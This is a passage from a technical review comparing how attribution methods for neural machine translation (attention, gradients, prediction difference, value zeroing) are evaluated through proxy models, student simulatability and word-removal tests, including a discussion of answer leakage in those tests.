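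| Prediction difference | 1.62 million | 1.25 million | about 2,200 |
| Gradient norm | 1.89 million | 1.54 million | about 1,700 |
| Attention | 1.97 million | 1.65 million | about 1,600 |
| Gradient times input | 2.62 million | 2.37 million | about 900 |

Every method produces one rule for each output word in the same training data, so a method with fewer different rules repeats them more often. With prediction difference, 77% of the rules occur only once, compared with 90% for gradient times input. A proxy can learn a repeated rule more easily, and the methods rank in the same order in this table as they do by perplexity.

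The explanation assumes that a trained model has learned general patterns and that a good explanation method recovers them. However, repeated rules are only weak evidence that a method has done so. A method that always selected the full stop at the end of the source and the first word of the prefix would produce very few different rules, all useless for predicting most words. A model may also use an unusual clue in an unusual sentence. A faithful explanation of that prediction is a rule that occurs only once, and the proxy will do badly on it.

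### The same test without retraining

A cheaper version of the test skips the proxy. It masks every context word outside the selected set and asks the original translation model for its prediction. Li and colleagues ran this version as a baseline, again with $k = 1$ and on Transformers:

| Task | Prediction difference | Gradient norm | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English, IWSLT | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |
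| German-English, WMT | 1,118 | 2,828 | 1,862 | 6,678 |
| Chinese-English, WMT | 165 | 435 | 336 | 1,616 |
| French-English, WMT | 1,647 | 2,810 | 4,271 | 6,704 |

These perplexities are very high. The perplexity of 13,400 is higher than the 8,876 that a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give, so the model often assigned high probability to the wrong word. It had learned to translate whole sentences, and its training data included none reduced to two words.

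An experiment on images shows how much such a mismatch can lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the values in each picture with a constant. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the values therefore still held enough information to identify most of the pictures, and most of the original fall happened because the first classifier had not been trained on damaged pictures.

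On German-English and Chinese-English WMT, the baseline ranks attention above gradient norm, the reverse of the trained proxy's ranking. Li and colleagues trust the proxy because its perplexities are lower. The baseline's instability is a better reason to discount the reversals. On Chinese-English IWSLT, resampled test sets as large as the original reproduced the baseline's ranking only 75.4% of the time, and sets 1% of that size only 53.0%, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

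Prediction difference ranks first under both versions, so its lead does not depend on training a proxy. But the baseline may favour it, because masking words is close to how prediction difference computes its scores.

After retraining, the model being evaluated is no longer the one that produced the explanations, a drawback Hooker and colleagues acknowledge for their version of the test. Masking keeps the original model but tests it on inputs it was not trained for, a problem the proxy model avoids because it is trained on such inputs.

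### A partial replication

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of all four methods in translation. The closest is *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), which treats an explanation as a message from an explainer to a "layperson", usually a simple model. The explainer picks a few words from the input, and the layperson tries to recover the original model's prediction from them. The measure is the share of the original model's predictions that the layperson recovers.

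The translation experiment used a recurrent English-German model with attention. The layperson received the $k$ selected source words, without their order, and the entire prefix.

| Source words given | Attention | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| 1 | 62.6% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 40.3% |

This result matches Li and colleagues' finding that attention does better than gradient times input, and extends it to a recurrent model, on which they had not tested attention. Treviso and Martins used the absolute value of the product, so a score with the wrong sign cannot explain why the gradient method did poorly. They suggest that the words with the largest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative.

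The top row is a useful control because it shows how well the proxy does with only the prefix. One source word chosen by gradient times input adds 13 percentage points, and one chosen by attention adds 41. Li and colleagues report no such control. They also give no perplexity for randomly chosen words or for a proxy with the whole context, so readers can't tell whether 119.5 is better than random selection would give, or how close 5.5 is to the best possible result.

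Treviso and Martins did not test gradient norm or removal in translation. On four text classification datasets and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored slightly higher than a removal method (81.0% against 78.7% on restaurant and business reviews, for example). But that method repeatedly removed whichever word had the most attention, so it mostly chose the same words as attention and is a poor substitute for prediction difference.

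### Selecting words with the answer in hand

Gradients and prediction difference are computed for a particular output word, which in this test is the word the proxy must predict. Attention weights are computed before the model chooses that word. The selected words may therefore carry information about the answer under gradients and prediction difference, and much less under attention. This is an inference from how the scores work, and no published study appears to have measured the effect in translation.

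Suppose that a model's two most likely words after "She" are nearly always "has" and "wrote", and that *gestern* ("yesterday") determines which one it outputs. For *Sie hat den Brief geschrieben* it outputs "has", and for *Sie hat gestern den Brief geschrieben* it outputs "wrote". Prediction difference is likely to select *hat* for "has" and *geschrieben* for "wrote". The proxy soon learns to predict "has" from *hat* and "wrote" from *geschrieben*, and its perplexity on these sentences approaches 1. If attention selects *geschrieben* both times, its proxy is given the same two words, "She" and *geschrieben*, before both outputs. When the two outputs are equally common, that proxy's perplexity can't fall below 2.

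Prediction difference wins easily, even though neither explanation includes the deciding word, *gestern*. The proxy could predict the outcome because the choice between *hat* and *geschrieben* already depended on it. Both are sensible answers to the question of what supports each word, but the test credits the method with information that the selected words did not give the model.

A selection method could exploit this using nothing from the translation model except its output. For each output word, it would select the source word most strongly associated with it in a large collection of translations. For "letter" it would pick *Brief*. A proxy could use such words very easily, and the rules would recur often, so the method would probably do well on both perplexity and rule counts. Running it as a control would show how much of the 5.5 is evidence about the model's workings.

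Research on classifiers supports the concern. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that if a method scores features for the predicted class, the top features can make that class look more likely than the whole input does, because they leave out evidence against it. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain", and omitting "denies" raises the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

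*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method similar to the dictionary method above. It builds explanations of classifiers' predictions from statistics on which tokens occur with which labels. These explanations passed EVAL-X, a check that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Have We Learned to Explain?* to detect explanations that encode the prediction.

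Treviso and Martins trained an explainer model and a layperson model together on film reviews. The layperson model recovered 93.0% of the classifier's predictions when the explainer had no access to them and 99.9% when it always had access, but with constant access the explainer used a much narrower range of words. They took this narrowing as a sign that the two models had settled on a trivial code. For their human study, they chose an explainer that was given the prediction 20% of the time by the end of training. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the layperson model recovered 93.5% of the predictions from this explainer's messages, while people recovered only 58.0%.

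Prediction difference was never trained to communicate with a proxy, so its selections cannot be a deliberate code of this kind. But the example shows that frequent, reusable rules are a more ambiguous sign than Li and colleagues suggest.

Information can also leak through the positions of the selected features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. If an explanation method masks the object, a retrained classifier can infer the answer from the location of the mask. Position matters little in the translation test. On the German-English Transformer, the feedforward proxy, which receives a bag of words without their positions, had a perplexity of 5.8 for prediction difference, almost as good as the self-attention proxy's 5.5, so any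 leak there must come mainly from which words the method selects.

Such leaks could most easily explain why attention trails gradient norm and prediction difference, because attention is the only one of the four methods without access to the answer. Access alone does not ensure a good result, since gradient times input also has it and comes last. Gradient norm has access too, but it ignores sign and may select a word that counts against the output. Prediction difference selects the words that most raise the output's probability, which are the ones most likely to point a proxy to the answer, so its lead over gradient norm may also be partly inflated.

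One could test how serious the leakage is by replacing the score for the chosen word with a measure of change over the whole vocabulary, such as the KL divergence in SPES. If prediction difference kept most of its lead, leakage would be a minor problem.

### Informative words and words the model used

Even without a leak, a proxy can predict the model's output from the wrong words. Suppose a model translating *Angela Merkel* has written "Angela" and next outputs "Merkel" because it copies *Merkel* from the source. An explanation that selected the German word *Angela* would be wrong about the model. But if nearly every Angela in the training data is Angela Merkel, a proxy will predict "Merkel" from *Angela* almost perfectly. Finding the mistake would require giving the model a sentence about a different Angela, such as Angela Müller.

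Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same tension for methods based on Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, and argue that the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. A newly trained proxy tends to reflect the data more than the model. Its labels come from the translation model, but it can learn to predict them from any regularity in the training sentences, including ones the translation model does not use.

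Retraining tests can also give higher scores to selections for reasons unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, examined the test of Hooker and colleagues, in which a method does well if a new classifier fails once the highlighted pixels are removed. Blurring an image's attribution map cannot add information about the classifier, yet the blurred maps did better in 76 of 81 comparisons. Text has no direct equivalent of blurring, but a method's preference for common words, or for words with a single usual translation, might have a similar effect on a translation proxy.

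These objections weaken the inference from a low perplexity to the claim that the model used the selected words. They mostly don't affect the poor result for gradient times input. The words it selected were hardly any use for predicting the output, even though the method had access to that output, and a method that regularly found the words the model relied on should have done better.

The systems that Li and colleagues explained were also small, and translation has since moved to large language models. Researchers still use removal to explain these models, but they haven't settled how it ranks against other methods. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) measures how much language models use the relevant context when they translate ambiguous pronouns. It applies both input erasure and ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to a word's raw score back through the layers, because explanation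 methods often disagree. *SyntaxShap* (2024) tests explanations of generated text by keeping the top-scoring words, replacing the rest with null tokens or random words, and running the same model again. This is a form of the masking baseline and has the same risk of giving the model unfamiliar inputs. In 2026, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained second models, but gave them whole attribution maps in addition to the full sentence, and attention ranked near the top.

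## Giving a student model the attribution maps

If an explanation describes how a model works, it should help someone predict the model's output. Researchers call this simulatability. In the original test, people guess a model's answer from the input alone, then guess again with the explanation. Later versions replace the people with a second model, so the test can use thousands of examples.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues applied the idea to translation in 2026. They took attribution maps from a trained translation model, the teacher, and gave them to an untrained one, the student. They rated an explanation method higher the more its maps improved the student's translations. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025), a smaller study by the same group, had tried the approach with three explanation methods.

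### How a map enters the student

The 2026 experiment has four steps:

1. Give the teacher a source sentence and its human translation, and compute an attribution map with one of eight methods.
2. Train the student on the source sentence, the translation and the map, which alters the attention scores in the student's encoder.
3. At test time, give the student a new source sentence together with its map, and let it translate.
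4. Compare its BLEU score with that of a baseline student trained without maps.

The teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The students had Marian-MT's architecture and learned to translate German, French and Arabic into English from 220,000 sentence pairs for each source language.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried four ways of combining a map with the student's attention scores. The most successful was multiplication:

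$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} \odot E\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys of all positions, $E$ is the map with each column scaled from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the scores and the map entry by entry. The other operators add the map to the scores, average the two, or replace the scores with the map.

Multiplication only partly acts as the gate they describe, which suppresses positions where the map is close to zero, because softmax still gives some weight to a score of zero. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and −1 and the map's entries are 1, 0 and 0, multiplying raises the third position's weight from 0.04 to 0.11. Multiplication probably works best because the student can learn larger scores, which strengthen the map's influence without a fixed limit. Adding entries between 0 and 1 can change the ratio of two weights by at most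 a factor of 2.7.

A map also has the wrong shape for an encoder. Its rows are source words and its columns are output words, whereas encoder self-attention has source positions on both sides. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues padded the map with zeros to make it fit. For *Sie hat den Brief geschrieben* ("She has written the letter"), the row for *geschrieben* would have its highest value in column 3, because "written" is the third English word. In the encoder, column 3 stands for the third German word, *den*, which has nothing to do with "written". The student can learn from this entry that the translation of *geschrieben* belongs in third place.

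### Gains of twenty BLEU points

The table gives BLEU scores for multiplication. In the first three columns of scores, the student had to match a human translation. In the last column, it had to match the teacher's own translation, which the maps explained.

| Map given to the student | Marian-MT, German-English | Marian-MT, French-English | mBART, German-English | Marian-MT's own output, German-English |
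|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 26.1 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 51.4 | 74.2 |
| Gradients at the last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 32.2 | 70.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 28.8 | 67.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 28.4 | 66.3 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 28.4 | 66.6 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 28.2 | 66.5 |
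| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 24.9 | 59.7 |

GradientSHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and random baselines. The methods ranked similarly on Arabic-English, where value zeroing scored 68.7 and attention 66.4, compared with a baseline of 40.7. Changing only four of the eight attention heads made little difference.

Gradient times input performed far worse than gradient norm in Li and colleagues' test, but here the two perform almost the same. The 2026 version ignores signs, so its result doesn't support the dot product that Li and colleagues tested.

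Depth also affects the scores, as gradients multiplied by the encoder's final vectors scored about four points higher than the same calculation on the input embeddings. Attention weights also apply to the encoder's final vectors, so part of their lead over the other gradient methods may come from avoiding the noise of a deep encoder. The two top methods, attention and value zeroing, are also related. In the 2025 study, 57% to 67% of the links from attention maps also appeared in value-zeroing maps, but only 22% to 25% appeared in gradient-norm maps.

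Attention did worse with mBART as the teacher. mBART's attention weights are concentrated on the last source token for every output word, so the other tokens have only small values after scaling. For German-English, adding, averaging or substituting these maps left the student slightly below its baseline, at 24.2 to 25.0 BLEU. Only multiplication helped, probably because it lets the student amplify the small values.

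Most maps made the student worse when applied to cross-attention, even though it seems the natural place for a map that links source words to output words. With addition, Marian-MT's attention maps lowered German-English BLEU from 25.8 to 16.9. The largest gain on any task was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients on French-English with multiplication. Attention maps lost 7.2 points in that setting. The ranking of attribution methods can thus reverse when the maps enter at a different point, even with the same maps, teacher and student design.

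Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the student makes errors when its translation departs from the reference. Each column of the map belongs to one word of the human translation, so a single extra word in the student's output misaligns every later column. This never happens during training, because the student always receives the preceding words of the human translation. A student that has learned to rely heavily on a very informative map could perform worst, which would fit attention's poor results.

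### A map that contains the answer

At test time, the student receives a map computed from the translation it is supposed to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle setting", treat the maps as a "memory" from which the student can reconstruct the target, and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods. However, that comparison is still questionable if some maps reveal more of the target than others.

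A student may have to choose between "She has written the letter" and "She wrote the letter", both valid translations of the same German sentence. The attribution map has five columns for the first and four for the second. After scaling, every real column contains a 1 and the padding contains only zeros, so the student could infer the length of the reference without learning anything about how the teacher chose its words.

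In one example from the 2026 study, a map brought the student's translation much closer to the human translator's wording. The source was *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre*, and the human translation was "I thought that would be the end of it". The baseline student wrote "I thought it was finished", which is a reasonable translation but had a BLEU score of only 9.9. With a value-zeroing map, the student wrote "I thought this might be the end of it" and scored 58.1. The German doesn't favour "the end of it" over "finished", so the map must have supplied information about the human translator's choice.

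Using the teacher's own output as the target brings the test closer to measuring faithfulness, because the student imitates the teacher rather than a human translator. But the maps still leak information about the target, since they are computed from the teacher's output and the student receives them at test time.

As controls, Nourbakhsh and colleagues gave students random maps and nearly diagonal ones, which encode the rough assumption that translations follow the source order. BLEU fell to 23.0 and 21.6 for German-English, and also fell on the other two tasks, so the gains need more meaningful maps than these. But neither control contains information about the words of the reference, so they cannot show whether the useful information concerns the teacher or the target.

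The 2025 study contains a better control, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues built it to find out what linguistic information the maps capture. They used an automatic tagger to make tables from the source sentence and the human translation. In one kind of table, an entry is 1 if the source word and the output word are the same part of speech, and 0 otherwise. Two other kinds match grammatical roles and types of named entity. These tables contain nothing from the teacher, and the students received them in training and at test time, just as they received the attribution maps.

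| Table given to the student | French-English | Spanish-Italian | German-English | English-Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Gradient norm | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Part-of-speech matches | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |
| Grammatical-role matches | 37.7 | 38.2 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
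| Named-entity matches | 27.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 11.6 |

Part-of-speech matches beat every attribution map on French-English and Spanish-Italian, and beat gradient norm on all four tasks. They do so only because they reveal something about the target. In the running example, the entry for *geschrieben* and "written" shows that the third English word is a verb, which rules out "She wrote the letter". A high score in this test therefore doesn't require any information about the model that the maps are meant to explain.

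However, attention maps did slightly better than the tables on German-English and much better on English-Danish. Attention maps also don't simply copy parts of speech. On French-English, they covered 27% of the part-of-speech matches and gradient-norm maps covered 25%, yet the two led to very different BLEU scores. Attention maps probably carry more specific information about which source word each output word translates. That is still information about the target, and a word-alignment program could supply it without access to the teacher. Neither study tried giving a student links from fast-align or GIZA++, which would be a valuable control.

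The 2025 gradient-norm results also reflect how the maps were prepared. The paper's formula keeps one link for each source word, to the output word with the highest score. Gradient norms are hard to compare across output words, because an uncertain prediction may have large gradients for every source word and so get most of the links. Attention weights add up to one for each output word, which limits this problem. In 2026, scaling each column separately removed the problem and kept the weaker scores. Gradient norm then improved on the baseline by eight points for German-English.

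### Leakage in other simulatability tests

Researchers who test written explanations of a model's answers have the same difficulty. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a simulator to predict a model's answer and measured how much an explanation helped it. They then separated the explanations that gave the answer away from those that did not. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the input. With $\text{LAS}_1$ for the average gain in accuracy on leaking examples and $\text{LAS}_0$ for the gain on the rest, their score is

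$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Suppose 90% of explanations leak and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the others raise it by 0.02. The ordinary average gain is 0.27, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 0.16.

This correction would be hard to apply to translation, because a check that hides the source sentence would not detect the leak. A map alone reveals hardly any words. The leak occurs when the student combines the map with the source, for instance by putting the translation of *geschrieben* in third place.

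A more suitable remedy is to include an explanation that deliberately leaks the answer, as the part-of-speech tables did by accident. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to predict the decisions of text classifiers. With ordinary class names, these simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, and explanations changed their predictions only a little. Replacing the names with labels such as "Class_1" was meant to make the simulators use the explanations, but a baseline that only named the predicted class then beat every concept-based explanation in the comparison. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such a baseline when class names are hidden.

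*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) continues the practice of supplying explanations at test time, giving its simulator explanations for unseen examples too. The choice of simulatability test can also change the conclusion. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two tests, one using a trained student and the other using a language model as a judge. For explanations based on attribution scores, improvements under the two tests had a weak or negative rank correlation.

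### Maps that are easy to reproduce

Nourbakhsh and colleagues looked for a property of the maps that would predict which ones help. They trained another small Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce a teacher's map from the source sentence and its translation. For each output word, they counted how many of the three highest-scoring source words in the teacher's map were also in the Attributor's top three.

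Across the explanation methods, this overlap correlated strongly with the student's BLEU score, at between 0.88 and 0.97 depending on the language pair and the operator. Reproducing the whole distribution of attribution scores mattered much less. The researchers conclude that a student gains most from maps whose top source words a Transformer can easily recover.

The correlation fits two explanations of why attention performs best. Attention maps might be regular because the teacher uses the source in a regular way, in which case a faithful method should also produce regular maps. Or a regular map may encode the target better. The Attributor learns to predict a map from a sentence pair, and the student has to predict the translation from the source sentence and a map. Both tasks are easier if the map depends on the sentence pair in a predictable way, whether or not the highlighted words affected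 the teacher's prediction. A faithful map of an irregular model would make both tasks harder.

An attribution map that is easy to reproduce doesn't necessarily help a student, either. mBART's attention maps were the easiest for the Attributor to reproduce, because the last source token nearly always scored highest. But maps that vary so little between sentences give a student almost no information, and these slightly harmed the German-English student under three of the four operators.

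### Why attention overtakes gradient norm

The 2026 results conflict with the 2020 ranking only on attention and gradient norm. Gradient norm beat attention on all six of Li and colleagues' Transformer tasks in 2020, but in 2026 attention beat gradient norm for every task and teacher when the maps entered the encoder by multiplication. Prediction difference, which ranked first in 2020, was not tested in 2026, and value zeroing is a poor substitute for it because it doesn't measure the output word's probability.

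The most likely reason is that attention has different access to the output word in the two tests. In Li and colleagues' test, attention was the only method that selected words without access to the output word, which put it at a disadvantage.

The 2026 student model receives the columns for all output words at once, so this disadvantage largely disappears. The attention weights for "written" don't depend on that word, but the weights for the next word do, because the prefix then includes "written". Chen and colleagues found that, in the right layer, these next-step weights are especially good at identifying which source word the previous output word translates. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all layers, which combines weights that match the current output word with weights that match the previous one. The average may blur the explanation of any single prediction, but it gives a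 student a good description of the complete translation.

The tests also depend on different properties of a map. The proxy receives only one source word and one prefix word, so a bad choice of either substantially harms its predictions. The student already receives every source word, and it gets no scores for the prefix. It needs information about how the source words correspond to the output, and a map with a clear pattern across the whole sentence can provide that even if its highest-scoring word is wrong for some predictions.

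Attention maps may perform best partly because they enter the student through its attention mechanism. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same maps did badly in cross-attention, where they came from.

### Taking the maps away at test time

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of a text classifier by giving them to student models only during training, so that the students could not read the test answers from them. The classifier, which acted as the teacher, labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The students learned to imitate it from the reviews, its labels and the 10% of words that each explanation method ranked highest. They then had to predict the teacher's labels for new reviews with no words highlighted.

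To check for label leakage, Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of a review if the label was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. A student that saw this highlighting at test time could get every label right. Students that saw it only during training did no better than students given no explanations, or did worse. In one experiment with 2,000 training reviews, students trained without explanations agreed with the teacher on 92.6% of new reviews, compared with 88.3% for students trained with the trivial ones.

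In the same experiment, attention raised agreement to 95.2% and integrated gradients raised it to 93.6%, while gradient norm, at 92.4%, made no real difference. These students learned by adjusting their own attention to match the highlighted words, which might favour attention as an explanation. But attention also gave the highest agreement for a recurrent student that had no attention mechanism and learned to predict the highlighted words as an extra task. With 8,000 training reviews, that student agreed with the teacher on 88.3% of new reviews when it learned from attention, 86.9% with gradient norm, 86.4% with random words and 85.1% with no explanation.

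Attention can therefore outperform gradient norm even when the maps have no access to the target, at least in classification, so the 2026 ranking is less likely to be purely a product of that access. This doesn't prove that attention is faithful, because the teacher was right about 93.5% of reviews and a student could imitate it better simply by learning which words usually express an opinion. Pruthi and colleagues also tried the test on 30 people, using equal numbers of reviews that the teacher had labelled correctly and incorrectly. Those who had studied attention explanations predicted 69% of the teacher's labels, and those who had studied random words predicted 75%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

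For translation, the two Nourbakhsh studies give good evidence that attention and value-zeroing maps describe the correspondence between a source sentence and a given translation more clearly than gradients taken at the input. This makes the maps useful for linking words or training a smaller model. But the correspondence is weak evidence of which source words the teacher needed for a particular output word, because a table of matching parts of speech can do as well or better. In their 2025 paper, Nourbakhsh and colleagues propose training students to absorb the maps so that they no longer need them at test time. A translation experiment that did this and included prediction difference would be a much fairer test of the 2020 ranking.

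## Removing the highlighted words and measuring the damage

A cheaper kind of test needs no student or proxy. Researchers remove the words that an explanation ranks highest, run the same model again and measure how much its prediction suffers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe two versions as the most common tests of word importance. Comprehensiveness is the damage from removing the top words, and sufficiency is the damage from keeping only those words. DeYoung and colleagues made both standard in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for text classifiers. With $R$ for the top words in the context $c_t$,

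$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid c_t \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(y \mid c_t) - P(y \mid R)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

In the running example, the model has produced "She has" and gives "written" a probability of 0.90. Suppose an explanation ranks *geschrieben* and "has" highest. If the probability is 0.05 without these two words and 0.60 with only these two, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Many papers divide by the drop in probability from removing the whole context. If an empty context gives "written" 0.02, that drop is 0.88 and the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.85/0.88 = 0.97. The normalised sufficiency is the share of the drop that keeping the two words prevents, (0.60 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.66, so higher is better for both normalised scores.

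The results depend on how many words $R$ contains. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) follows the usual practice of averaging over several sizes, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

### When the output is a whole sentence

One way to adapt the test to translation is to keep the output fixed and measure its total log-probability. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls the result the top-$k$ drop:

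$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \setminus R)$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the response fixed in its tests of six language models. The logarithm can give a single word great weight. An output word whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.0001 adds about as much to the drop as 13 words whose probabilities are halved. As with prediction difference, fixing the output leaves out the indirect effects that pass through the prefix.

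The other way, which includes those effects, is to have the model produce a new translation of the damaged sentence and measure how far BLEU falls. Both methods need one score per source word for the whole sentence, so researchers have to combine the columns of the attribution map, and how they combine them can affect the ranking.

### Integrated gradients against attention

He, Tu and colleagues (2019) ran the main test of this kind in translation, in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*. They trained Transformers to translate between English and each of Chinese, French and Japanese, in both directions, on 1.9 to 35.5 million sentence pairs. They also trained an RNN-Search model for Chinese-English. For each source word, they added up its integrated gradients over all the output words, using 300 steps from a baseline of zero vectors. For attention, they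 took the word's largest weight for any output word, because this worked better than adding the weights.

They then deleted up to five words per sentence, replaced those words' embeddings with zeros, or substituted other words of the same part of speech. For comparison, they did the same to random words, random content words (mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives) and words that were frequent in the training data.

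On Chinese-English, the words selected by integrated gradients did the most damage under all three changes. With five words changed, BLEU was more than 4 points lower than with random words and about 1 point lower than with words selected by attention. Content words and frequent words did little more damage than random ones, and with zero vectors the frequent words did less. In the other five directions, words selected by integrated gradients also did the most damage and random words the least. With five words set to zero, BLEU fell by 55% for the Chinese-English Transformer and by 64% for RNN-Search.

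Attention may have done worse partly because of the choice of layer. He and colleagues used the Transformer's last layer, where Li, Li and colleagues found very poor alignments for Chinese-English. But integrated gradients also beat attention on RNN-Search, which has only one set of attention weights. Scoring each source word by its largest weight may also have hurt attention, since a word that dominates one output word gets a high score even if the rest of the output doesn't depend on it.

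BLEU measures agreement with a human translation, not with the model's original output. If the model mistranslates *Brief*, removing the word may not lower BLEU at all, even though the model relied on it. Comparing the new translation with the model's first translation would have come closer to testing faithfulness.

He and colleagues also used the scores to look for words that the model had failed to translate. Annotators found 553 such words in 500 Chinese-English translations. Words the model ignored should have low importance, so He and colleagues flagged the lowest-scoring 15% of source words. The F1 score was 0.342 for integrated gradients and 0.119 for attention. Even 0.342 is too low for reliable error detection, but the difference supports the ranking from the removal test without relying on altered inputs.

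### Which words mattered

To find out which kinds of word were important, He and colleagues compared each kind's share of the total importance with its share of the source words. In Chinese-English, for example, nouns made up 38.3% of the words and received 40.7% of the importance, a relative increase of 6%.

| Word class | Chinese-English | English-French | English-Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | +6% | +4% | −8% |
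| Verbs | −3% | −10% | −3% |
| Adjectives | −9% | −5% | −6% |
| Prepositions | −9% | +10% | +17% |
| Determiners | 0% | −1% | −8% |
| Punctuation | −4% | −9% | +25% |

He and colleagues suggest that punctuation matters for Japanese because it marks groups of words that the model has to reorder. Most of the other differences are small, which fits the poor results from removing random content words.

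The number of output words that a source word corresponds to made a larger difference. In Chinese-English, words that corresponded to two or more output words made up 8.7% of the source but received 14.6% of the importance. Part of this difference arises automatically because the method adds up a word's scores over the whole output. All these figures come from integrated gradients, so they describe importance as that method defines it. He and colleagues did not check them by removing each class of word.

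### One word at a time favours prediction difference

When $R$ contains a single word, comprehensiveness equals prediction difference. The word with the largest prediction difference therefore causes the largest drop by definition, provided the test removes words in the same way as the method. If prediction difference scores best on this test, that is not evidence that it explains the model better than other methods.

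The test can separate the methods only when it removes several words together, and the result then depends on interactions between words. Prediction difference misses these interactions because it scores each word on its own. In the earlier example, either the German question mark or "What" in the prefix is enough to predict a question mark. Suppose the probability is 0.90 with all the words present, 0.80 without "has" and 0.05 without both clues. Prediction difference ranks "has" first and does best in the one-word test, where the probability falls by 0.10. In the two-word test, its top two words are "has" and one of the clues, so removing them still lowers the probability by only about 0.10. If a method ranks both clues highest, the test removes both and the probability falls by 0.85.

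Experiments by He and colleagues show a similar reversal. They scored each source word by how much BLEU fell when they set that word alone to zero. Removing the word this method ranked highest did more damage than removing the one integrated gradients ranked highest, but when they removed two or more words, integrated gradients' choices did more damage. Like prediction difference, the BLEU method ignores interactions between words, but it is only a rough guide to how prediction difference would perform, since the BLEU score of one sentence is a much cruder measure than a probability.

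Recomputing the scores after each removal would help. In the question mark example, removing the German question mark raises the prediction difference of "What" from zero to 0.85.

### Building up the smallest sufficient set

Another approach is to search directly for a group of words. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, look for the smallest set of context words from which the model would still choose the same output word:

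$$\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} P(y' \mid S) = y_t$$

Finding the smallest set of words that makes $y_t$ rank first is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Greedy rationalization starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of $y_t$, stopping as soon as $y_t$ ranks first. On 40 prompts short enough for an exhaustive search, its sets were on average 1.2 times the minimum size, compared with 2.6 for the best attention method and 4.1 for the gradient norm.

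Ordinary models handle such small sets of words badly. When GPT-2 received only the word "the", placed somewhere other than the first position, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on contexts with randomly missing words. This did not harm its predictions on complete contexts.

For translation, Vafa and colleagues used a German-English Transformer trained on IWSLT 2014. For other explanation methods, they added words in order of their scores until the model could predict the output word. In one test, they joined pairs of unrelated sentences and their translations, then checked whether the explanation of a word in one translation included source words from the wrong sentence. In another, they checked whether the first source word added matched a human alignment.

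| Method | Source words needed | Wrong-sentence words per explanation | Explanations with any such word | First word matches a human link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 4.9 | 0.12 | 9% | 64% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 0.40 | 6% | 63% |
| Attention, all layers | 10.7 | 0.58 | 8% | 66% |
| Attention, last layer | 10.8 | 0.63 | 9% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 2.08 | 23% | 42% |
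| Gradient times input | 13.2 | 6.25 | 42% | 40% |

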